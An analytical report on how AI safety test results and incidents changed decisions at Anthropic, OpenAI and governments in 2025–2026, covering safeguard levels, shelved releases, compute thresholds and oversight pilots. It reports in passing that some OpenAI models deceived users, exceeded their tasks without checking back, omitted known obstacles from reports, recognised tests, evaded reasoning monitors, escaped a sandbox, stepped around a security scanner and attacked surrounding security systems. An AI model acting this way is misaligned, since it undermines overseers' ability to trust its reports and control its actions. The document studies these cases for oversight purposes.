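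## When test results changed AI companies' decisions and when they did not

AI companies sometimes announce a precaution soon after a worrying test result, but they may have planned it anyway or had another reason for it. It is reasonable to say that an indicator changed a decision if four conditions hold:

- The company had a rule or plan on record before the reading.
- The reading came before the action.
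- The action departed from the plan, or from what the company normally did.
- Other explanations, such as an accident or political pressure, fit the facts less well.

Outsiders rarely see a company's plans, so they often have to use an expected release date, or the company's treatment of a similar model, to infer what it would have done without the test result. An indicator can also be useful without changing a decision. Many results rightly confirm the existing plan, and a rule can lead a company to prepare safeguards long before any model reaches the threshold.

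### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any earlier Anthropic model had. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier model had ASL-2 safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Opus 4 had ASL-3 safeguards, which add protection against sophisticated attackers other than governments.

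Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company's policy required the higher level, ASL-3, if a model reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed it. The company describes this as a precaution that the policy allowed, but by its own summary of the rule, the policy required ASL-3 if Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. On either reading, uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to apply stronger safeguards without proof that Opus 4 was dangerous.

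Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 but that later models might. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company therefore started putting the new safeguards in place before Opus 4 was ready. The change came partly from the rule and an earlier model's results, which is how an early trigger is supposed to work.

Claude Sonnet 4 provides the best evidence that Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because of that model's capabilities. Anthropic assessed Sonnet 4 in the same report, found it generally less capable, and released it under ASL-2. If ASL-3 had been a general upgrade or a publicity exercise, Anthropic would probably have applied it to both models. The comparison is imperfect because a company might also have commercial reasons to put fewer restrictions on one of its models.

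Anthropic's new safeguards included programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are so large that copying them at the restricted speed would take a thief a long time, which would give Anthropic a better chance of noticing. The safeguards required a moderate amount of extra computing power and blocked some harmless requests.

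This case passes the test with respect to safeguards. There is no sign that the assessment delayed Opus 4, so the case does not show what Anthropic would have done if the safeguards had not been ready.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, the Framework also requires such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

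OpenAI rates a model Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

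| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Before 7 August | After the security incident involving Hugging Face, stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused work on it that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
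| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| Later in September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The restrictions of 7 August are the clearest case of test results changing a company's decision. The rule was already on record, OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before, and it then stopped work that was under way. It acted slightly earlier than the Framework required, because the Framework refers to a model that "reaches" Critical and OpenAI knew only that Astra might have done so. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

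OpenAI's monitoring rules help separate the effect of the test from the effect of the incident. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the 7 August finding, it extended this monitoring to every other use of Astra with tools. The incident does not explain the extension well, because the extension followed directly from the worrying test result and applied only to the model that produced it.

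The cause of the two-week training pause is much less clear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the pause after the incident and says it was meant to make the training systems more secure. The company's statement of 18 August names both the incident and the evidence about Astra. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company telling reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) links the slowdown to a model that had escaped its sandbox. The pause covered OpenAI's latest models in general, not just Astra, which suggests that the incident was the cause, but these accounts are not enough to be confident.

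The same problem affects the largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI delayed the run while it set higher safety and security requirements for the training environment. The finding about Astra was a good reason to do this, because its successors would probably be at least as capable, but so was the incident, which had exposed weaknesses in the research environment. The delay was real, since OpenAI had planned the run and it could not yet proceed on 18 August.

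### How OpenAI decided that Astra was safe enough to release

By 1 September, OpenAI had better evidence of what Astra could do. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the training data might have included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. The expert tests support the Critical rating more strongly than the perfect score does, because they used the kind of target that the threshold describes.

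OpenAI could release a model rated Critical if it showed that safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and it concluded that Astra's did. In tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity and at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It expected these measures to interrupt more legitimate work than it would like.

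The word "sufficiently" is the weak point, because OpenAI did not state how many forbidden requests its safeguards had to stop in total. In that test, about one in 12 got past the model's own refusals, though other safeguards might have stopped many of those. The public knew what would make Astra count as dangerous, but OpenAI published no threshold for the refusal rate, a key control indicator here. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a rate of 85 percent would also have been enough.

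OpenAI says that it delayed parts of Astra's release while it worked on the safeguards. This is plausible, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the government of its plans to delay. But Axios reports that the release date was unclear beforehand, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long the delay was. The rating changed how OpenAI developed Astra and who could use its cyber abilities, and it probably changed the release date too.

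### Why OpenAI shelved one model and released the next

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company dropping a planned release after safety tests. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reports that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original task without checking back for further directions.

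OpenAI changed its plan after seeing the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is less clear that the company had a rule on record for doing so. The Framework's High and Critical levels measure what a model can do, whereas Astra failed because of how it behaved. In August OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and *Path to Astra* mentioned stricter alignment thresholds, but neither specified how much deception would stop a release. The decision therefore looks like a judgement based on test results rather than a response to a trigger that outsiders could have checked.

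OpenAI was also under political pressure. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that AI executives were due to meet President Donald Trump the next day, at a time when technology companies faced demands for more accountability. A company might want to show its caution before such a meeting. However, The Wall Street Journal broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date of the announcement. The fault Jain described was also specific to this model. On balance, the test results explain the delay better than political pressure does.

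OpenAI may have given up relatively little with this decision. GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks earlier, so the company was shelving an improvement to a product that customers could already use. This does not make the test results less important to the decision, but a company that shelves an update might not shelve a model it needs to keep up with competitors.

In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's test report, which found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but worse on some. GPT-6.2 Astra more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the omitted obstacles, titled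 "Blocker Deception".

OpenAI may require a new model to behave roughly as well overall as the last one it released, which would explain both decisions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than previous models, so it would have failed that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed despite its weaknesses. But this is a guess. The report mainly compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra rather than the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so those comparisons do not show how much OpenAI had fixed.

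If that is the standard, it could let risk creep up, as could policies that judge each model against what is already available. Mowshowitz also argues that similar scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the risks are growing while models that recognise tests make the results less reliable. OpenAI could address both problems by publishing a fixed level for each important kind of misbehaviour.

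Test results changed some of GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. Before launch, OpenAI found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks and made it refuse more high-risk requests, which partly solved the problem. OpenAI also increased monitoring because GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. As with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI responded to a crossed capability threshold by adding safeguards, then released the model.

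Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to a private company making such decisions alone. The objection is strongest when the company would bear only part of the harm. An outside body would still need to know what OpenAI's tests measured and what result counts as a failure, so publishing that information would be useful whoever makes the final decision.

### Moonshot's change to its training data

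Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its Kimi K3.1 Pro model's training data. Tse and colleagues consider this kind of safeguard among the most durable for open models.

However, the change is hard to attribute to an indicator. As with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a test of the finished model would have come too late, so any result that influenced Moonshot must have come from earlier work or from another company's model. There is also no clear rule to compare the action with. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed nine companies whose policies contained capability thresholds, and Moonshot was not among them. The company may well have acted because of test results, but the case does not meet the first condition. It shows that a developer can adopt a costly safeguard without a published threshold.

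### Anthropic's revised policy

A company can also respond to a threshold by changing the policy that contains it. Anthropic (2026) published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions relied on if-then commitments. Anthropic had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A public roadmap sets goals for security and other safeguards, and Anthropic will grade its own progress. The company says these goals are not "hard commitments". It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some circumstances, give outside experts an almost complete version to review.

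One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for the change was that the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models pass most of the tests that are quick to run, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

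The company also blamed governments for moving slowly and becoming more interested in competitiveness. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other developers to act together. Finally, it expected that no company could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report that described the strongest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

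Doubt about the test results weakened Anthropic's argument for action by others, but it did not prevent the company from acting itself. Under its old policy, Anthropic did not need to know that a model had crossed a threshold before taking precautions. It was enough that the company could not show the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic says that it did take precautions in such cases, as it had with Opus 4.

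The burden of the later levels probably mattered more. Anthropic could adopt ASL-3 at what it calls a reasonable cost. If a future model had required safeguards that nobody could build, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back while its competitors continued. The company changed the policy before it faced that choice, because it decided that it could not rely on being able to carry out the response the policy required. No new test result had shown that the old thresholds were too strict.

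Critics call the revision a broken promise, and whether they are right depends largely on what Anthropic had promised. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay published in May 2025 before Opus 4 came out, had already accused the company of weakening its commitments. It describes the central idea of such policies as a commitment not to release a model that tests show to be too risky until there are sufficient safeguards. Axios also writes that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew what the company could handle. Anyone who relied on those commitments has a fair complaint, because the commitments mattered most when keeping them would be expensive.

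Anthropic says in its defence that it always intended to revise the policy as models changed. It also points out that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that complying would have been easy and the commitment would have meant little. Changing the policy openly was more honest, and it gave others a chance to object before a dangerous model arrived. But the change also means that outsiders should give less weight to any promise that a company may be unable to keep unless its competitors act too.

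Version 3.0 may produce better information than the earlier policy did because of its regular reports and outside reviews, but it ties fewer fixed actions to that information. Regulators and customers who read the reports will learn more about Anthropic's models but will be less able to predict what the company will do about a bad result.

OpenAI is also revising its policy, for a different reason. On 18 August it announced that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current Preparedness Framework. The Framework focused on what models could do, but that summer's events exposed problems with how OpenAI trained and tested them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) argues that the next version should be judged by whether it makes the emergency safeguards permanent. If OpenAI can remove them whenever they become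 inconvenient, outsiders can infer little from them about its future conduct.

### Whether safeguards change more readily than release dates

In these cases, companies changed safeguards more often than they cancelled or clearly postponed a release.

| Model | Change in safeguards | Change in release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | First use of ASL-3 | None reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stricter controls during development, more monitoring, limited access to cyber abilities | Some delay, of unknown length |
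| GPT-6.1 Astra | None reported | October launch cancelled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | More refusals and monitoring | None reported |

This is partly because of how the companies wrote their policies. A capability threshold usually requires safeguards, not a delay, so the release date moves only if the safeguards take longer to prepare than the rest of the product. Anthropic started early enough to have ASL-3 ready for Opus 4, while OpenAI was still strengthening its research systems when Astra's results arrived. An unchanged release date can therefore mean either that the company prepared well or that it set a low standard, and evaluators can tell which by examining how well the safeguards work.

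Companies also have a financial reason to add safeguards rather than cancel a release. They can still sell a model with added safeguards, even if monitoring uses more computing power and some customers find their work blocked. If they cancel, they lose that income and may fall behind competitors. Executives are therefore likely to look hard for a safeguard that makes release acceptable before they consider stopping.

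GPT-6.1 Astra may have been an exception because of the kind of problem it had. A developer can restrict who uses a model that criminals might misuse, but such restrictions help much less when the model itself deceives its users and exceeds its instructions, because this can happen with any customer. Monitoring can catch some of this behaviour, but OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that monitoring could not replace good alignment. Fixing the behaviour may require further training, which takes time. One case cannot establish a pattern, but this one suggests that tests of a model's conduct may be more likely to stop a release than tests of its abilities.

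The public record probably exaggerates how much more often test results change safeguards than release dates. Companies like to announce new protections but often keep their planned release dates secret. A model that spends an extra month in testing may leave no public trace, and the public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra only after a newspaper reported on it. To make delays visible, a developer could give an outside auditor its planned release date before the final safety tests and let the auditor report any change.

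### Whether incidents move companies more than scores do

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI acted quickly on both an incident and a test result, which allows a rough comparison. It stopped a wide range of research runs immediately after the Hugging Face incident, and it acted on Astra's test results within a day. But the incident affected many models, while most of the measures that clearly followed from the test results applied to Astra.

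An incident may have broader effects than a high test score because it is harder to dispute. A high score shows that a model could cause harm under certain conditions, but people can question whether those conditions are realistic. Once agents have compromised another organisation's systems, the existing precautions were clearly inadequate. An incident can also reveal a problem that capability tests do not measure. OpenAI found afterwards that the safeguards it used for released models would have prevented this incident, but the research environment lacked equivalent protection. Measuring the models' hacking skill would not have revealed that gap.

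During internal use, an OpenAI model designed to work on tasks for long periods tried to get around a security scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused the model's internal use because of such incidents, rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions, and turned the incidents into new tests.

Companies can use incidents to design tests that inform later decisions. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. When GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to develop attacks and lacked its usual safeguards, it tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests. Astra never tried. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about this kind of failure and had trained Astra to avoid it, so the test is weaker evidence about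 failures that have not happened yet. Astra may also have recognised some of the tests, which would make its record less informative.

Companies can act before an incident occurs. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 without waiting for anyone to misuse a model to build a weapon, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests. However, OpenAI had tightened its alignment standards after the Hugging Face incident, so that incident may have contributed to the decision to shelve Astra. How a company responds to a test score can depend on what it has recently learned from its mistakes.

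An indicator for the most serious risks is useful only if it prompts action before an incident. Developers can learn from smaller failures if they record them and decide in advance how to respond. For example, under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule specifies the responsible teams, the deadline and the action, so it is more precise than the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, much as Anthropic's policy did for Opus 4.

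## When measurements changed government policy and when they did not

A company can act on a test result within a day, as OpenAI did with Astra, but a government usually needs an indicator that it can write into a rule. The main indicator now in law is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. This number is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is.

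### Training compute as a legal threshold

Developers can estimate training compute with a common rule of thumb: about six operations for every parameter (a number the model learns) and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is above the level in the European Union's AI Act but only about a quarter of the level in California's law.

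| Rule | Level | What a developer above the level must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model and report serious incidents | In force |
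| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents | In force |

President Trump revoked the US order soon after taking office (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, although its developer can argue otherwise. The duties for such models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine developers a year later. California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that exceed its compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*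 (2026).

### Why lawmakers chose an indirect measure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) best explains the choice. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold.

The main advantage of basing legal duties on compute is that developers budget for compute before training starts, so they know early which duties will apply. Test results are available only after the model is built, and user numbers only after release. A law cannot sensibly require developers to handle training data carefully if they find out only after training that the law applies to them.

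Compute is also relatively easy to measure and check. There are fairly authoritative methods for counting operations, and the companies that run data centres may be able to confirm a developer's figure. Bommasani and colleagues consider outside checks important because, under an earlier AI rule in New York, companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and many showed no sign of complying.

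Finally, a number of operations suits a yes-or-no duty. Danger increases gradually, but a developer either has to file a report or does not.

Compute has serious flaws as a measure of danger. Different types of model need very different amounts, which is why the 2023 order set a separate, much lower threshold for biological models. Compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for. It is becoming harder to interpret because developers increasingly use computing power when a model answers a question instead of when they train it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power during a test changes both its measured ability and how fast leading models appear to improve.

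The threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, well below California's level. By 2027 it would be below the EU's level too. To keep covering models with that ability, a regulator would have to halve its threshold every year.

### Using compute as a first filter

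Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to choose a threshold that suits the rule's purpose. If the aim is to spare start-ups, the threshold could be a number of employees. Test results are a better fit for preventing misuse, and the number of users is a better fit for limiting disruption across society. They caution against relying on a developer's general size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. They also recommend that compute never be the only criterion, and that if governments use it at all, it should be a first filter that is easy to apply and identifies models that deserve a closer look.

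A compute threshold can reduce the cost of finding dangerous models. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, of which 10 are dangerous, and a thorough evaluation costs $1 million per model. Evaluating all of them would cost $1 billion. If the threshold selects 50 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, the regulator spends $50 million and misses one dangerous model. Blocking every model above the threshold would also block 41 safe ones, so it makes more sense to require tests and reports, as the laws in the table mostly do.

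The missed model is probably a small one with unusual abilities, perhaps because it was trained on a larger model's answers. A quick, cheap test could serve as a second criterion to catch it. If the test selected 20 more models, including the dangerous one, evaluating them would cost another $20 million. That would be worthwhile if catching the model prevented harm worth more than the $20 million plus the cost of the quick tests.

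The EU AI Act has a version of this second route. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations based on other evidence, including its test results, the size of its training data and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical thresholds miss.

California followed the advice only in part. SB 53 bases its heavier duties on both compute and revenue, so a small developer with a dangerous model avoids them, and a model's test results do not affect whether the law covers it. The law does require a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to be able to replace the metric as well as adjust the threshold, but in California the legislature would have to adopt either change.

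Lawmakers had some reason to hesitate to base legal duties on test results. It is unclear which evaluations are trustworthy enough, and AISI's finding means that a law would have to specify how much computing power the model may use during the test. When Bommasani and colleagues invited comments on a draft, respondents disagreed about whether compute thresholds were necessary, but everyone who discussed the thresholds acknowledged that they had significant flaws.

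### Whether any milestone has changed policy

Test results have affected law less than compute has. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote, "Policy did not change dramatically in response to any single capability milestone". They also described AI models as having limited ability to independently carry out complex operations relevant to national security.

The second description soon needed revision. In April, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated multi-step cyberattack. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. That result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, but it shows that the model could complete the attack, at least under controlled conditions with explicit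 instructions and access to the system.

The British government responded within days. On 15 April, two ministers cited AISI's evaluation of Mythos in an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They wrote that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyberattack than any model AISI had assessed before, and that the abilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Doubling every four months means growth by a factor of 8 in a year, compared with 2.8 at the earlier rate.

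The evaluation clearly influenced the letter, but its effect on policy was modest. The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board meetings, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for a free warning service. These steps were voluntary, and the ministers noted that they recommended the same ones against traditional attacks. The new information had little decision value for businesses that had already taken the steps, but it gave those that had put them off a reason to act sooner.

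A month later, the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, published a statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. It says that leading AI models can already do more than a skilled practitioner in cyber operations, faster and at lower cost, but it names no specific evaluation. A footnote says the statement is not intended to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless calls it a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. A bank that takes weeks to fix a known flaw might have satisfied its supervisor before, but could now find the delay harder to justify. Evidence about AI can therefore change what a law requires in practice even when its text stays the same.

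### The American shift towards testing

The US government made a larger change on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that uses models' cyber abilities instead of their training compute to define which ones need special attention. It directs agencies to develop a classified set of tests, and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order says that it does not authorise a mandatory licence.

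The order came about eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and after what the law firm Paul Weiss calls more than a year of a completely hands-off federal approach. The order mentions neither Mythos nor any test result, so the evidence that Mythos caused the change is weaker than in the British case. Under the test for whether an indicator changed a company's decision, this case would meet the conditions on timing and departure from normal practice but fail the first condition, because the government had no public rule for responding to such a result.

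If the classified tests took 22 days, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did, officials would have eight days of the 30-day access period left to warn the operators of vulnerable systems. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days, which would have left 68 days for those warnings.

Later in June the administration went further than the order and asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The source cited security concerns. Without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether a test result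 prompted the request or what result would have made it unnecessary.

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Evaluation it cites | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | UK ministers' letter to businesses | AISI's tests of Mythos | None |
| 15 May | UK statement to financial firms | None named | No new rules, but a signal about existing ones |
| 2 June | US executive order | None named, but orders new tests | Binds agencies, voluntary for developers |
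| 25 June (reported) | US request to limit GPT-5.6 | No official text published | A request |

Sarma and colleagues' observation is therefore out of date if "policy" includes what officials ask companies to do. Within three months of Mythos, the US government went from little involvement in releases to asking for limits on one. The observation still largely holds for legislation, and it is unclear whether one milestone or a general rise in cyber abilities caused the change.

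### Thresholds that the public cannot see

The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. The NSA has a leading role in the programme, but its deputy director would not identify the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) had called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that it was unclear which models it covered.

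Keeping the questions and the pass mark secret prevents a developer from tuning its model to score just below the threshold. Secrecy might also keep detailed cyber tests from helping attackers. But a developer that does not know the threshold cannot prepare the right safeguards before training, as it could if the threshold were a number of operations. The order partly addresses this by letting developers ask whether a model still in development would be covered.

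The public loses more, because it cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on leading models. If it did, publication did not stop entirely, because CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, is public. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the test questions secret but publish which kinds of ability count, which models are covered and what the government asked their developers to do.

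### Influence on law and influence on argument

Test results appear to have had much more influence on public argument than on legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced in September that OpenAI supported four California bills. He wrote that the company had not endorsed some of them before but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. This is direct evidence that new capabilities changed a lobbyist's position, although OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how governments regulate it. But the California legislature had already passed all four bills, so the endorsement could influence only whether the governor signed them.

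Congress has been slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills passed committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more ambitious proposals now under discussion, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast a developer's models become more capable.

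If any of these bills passed, a test result could have direct legal force in the United States. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If cyber abilities kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 23-fold in that time. Tests and thresholds that seemed suitable when Congress passed the law could be obsolete before anyone used them, so the regulator would need the power to revise both.

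Voluntary agreements are quicker, but the main public one does not depend on test results either. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A fixed date is useful because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. The auditors may produce useful measurements, but the agreement will change decisions about models only if someone has also decided what should happen after a bad result.

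### How much evidence a staged pilot can supply

Oversight should be easier to tie to evidence when a decision is small and reversible. Suppose a state runs a pilot that lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit, and loosens its oversight in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

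The number of patients determines how much evidence the state will have at each stage. The table shows the chance that reviewers would see at least one error, assuming each patient gets one prescription and reviewers notice every mistake.

| True error rate | Chance of seeing an error in 100 patients | Chance of seeing an error in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
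| 0.5% | 39% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% |

If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the state can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 3 percent. If the first 500 contain none, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent. The pilot is therefore large enough to catch common mistakes, but it would probably miss a serious reaction that affects one patient in 10,000.

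That may be acceptable if the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The same schedule would be much too short for drugs that can kill. To be 95 percent confident that fatal errors affect fewer than one patient in 10,000, a regulator would need to observe about 30,000 patients without a fatal error.

The patient counts would work better as triggers if they were paired with a maximum number of errors. For example, if the state wanted to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 percent, it could stop reviewing every decision after 500 patients only if reviewers had found no more than one error.

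Reviewers will also miss some errors, especially if they see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view. If they notice only half, finding no errors among 500 patients shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.2 percent. The state could estimate how many errors they miss by having a second physician assess some patients without seeing the AI's recommendation.

The weekly sample is instead meant to detect whether the system gets worse. Suppose reviewers check 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the error rate to 1 percent. On average, the first error would take about five weeks to appear in the sample, and until then every mistake outside the sample would reach a patient unreviewed. It would be safer to return to checking every prescription for a while after each major update.

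## Whether governments and funders act on forecasts

Governments and charitable funders have paid for forecasts for more than a decade, but few decisions are publicly known to have changed as a result. In 2026 this led to a dispute, mostly within effective altruism, over whether forecasting deserves funding at all. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to help others, and it has paid for much of the forecasting.

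### Two criticisms from forecasters

Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, argues that forecasting is a tool without a clear problem to solve. Abramovitch, who was the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold Markets for about a year, estimates that funders in the movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and sees little sign that this has improved decisions. Work on other causes with the same donors has results that can be counted, such as hens out of cages or malaria deaths prevented. Abramovitch suspects that the funding continues because forecasting is enjoyable and has become part of the movement's culture. If forecasts were useful, Abramovitch argues, most of the money would go to teams answering important questions rather than to platforms and software.

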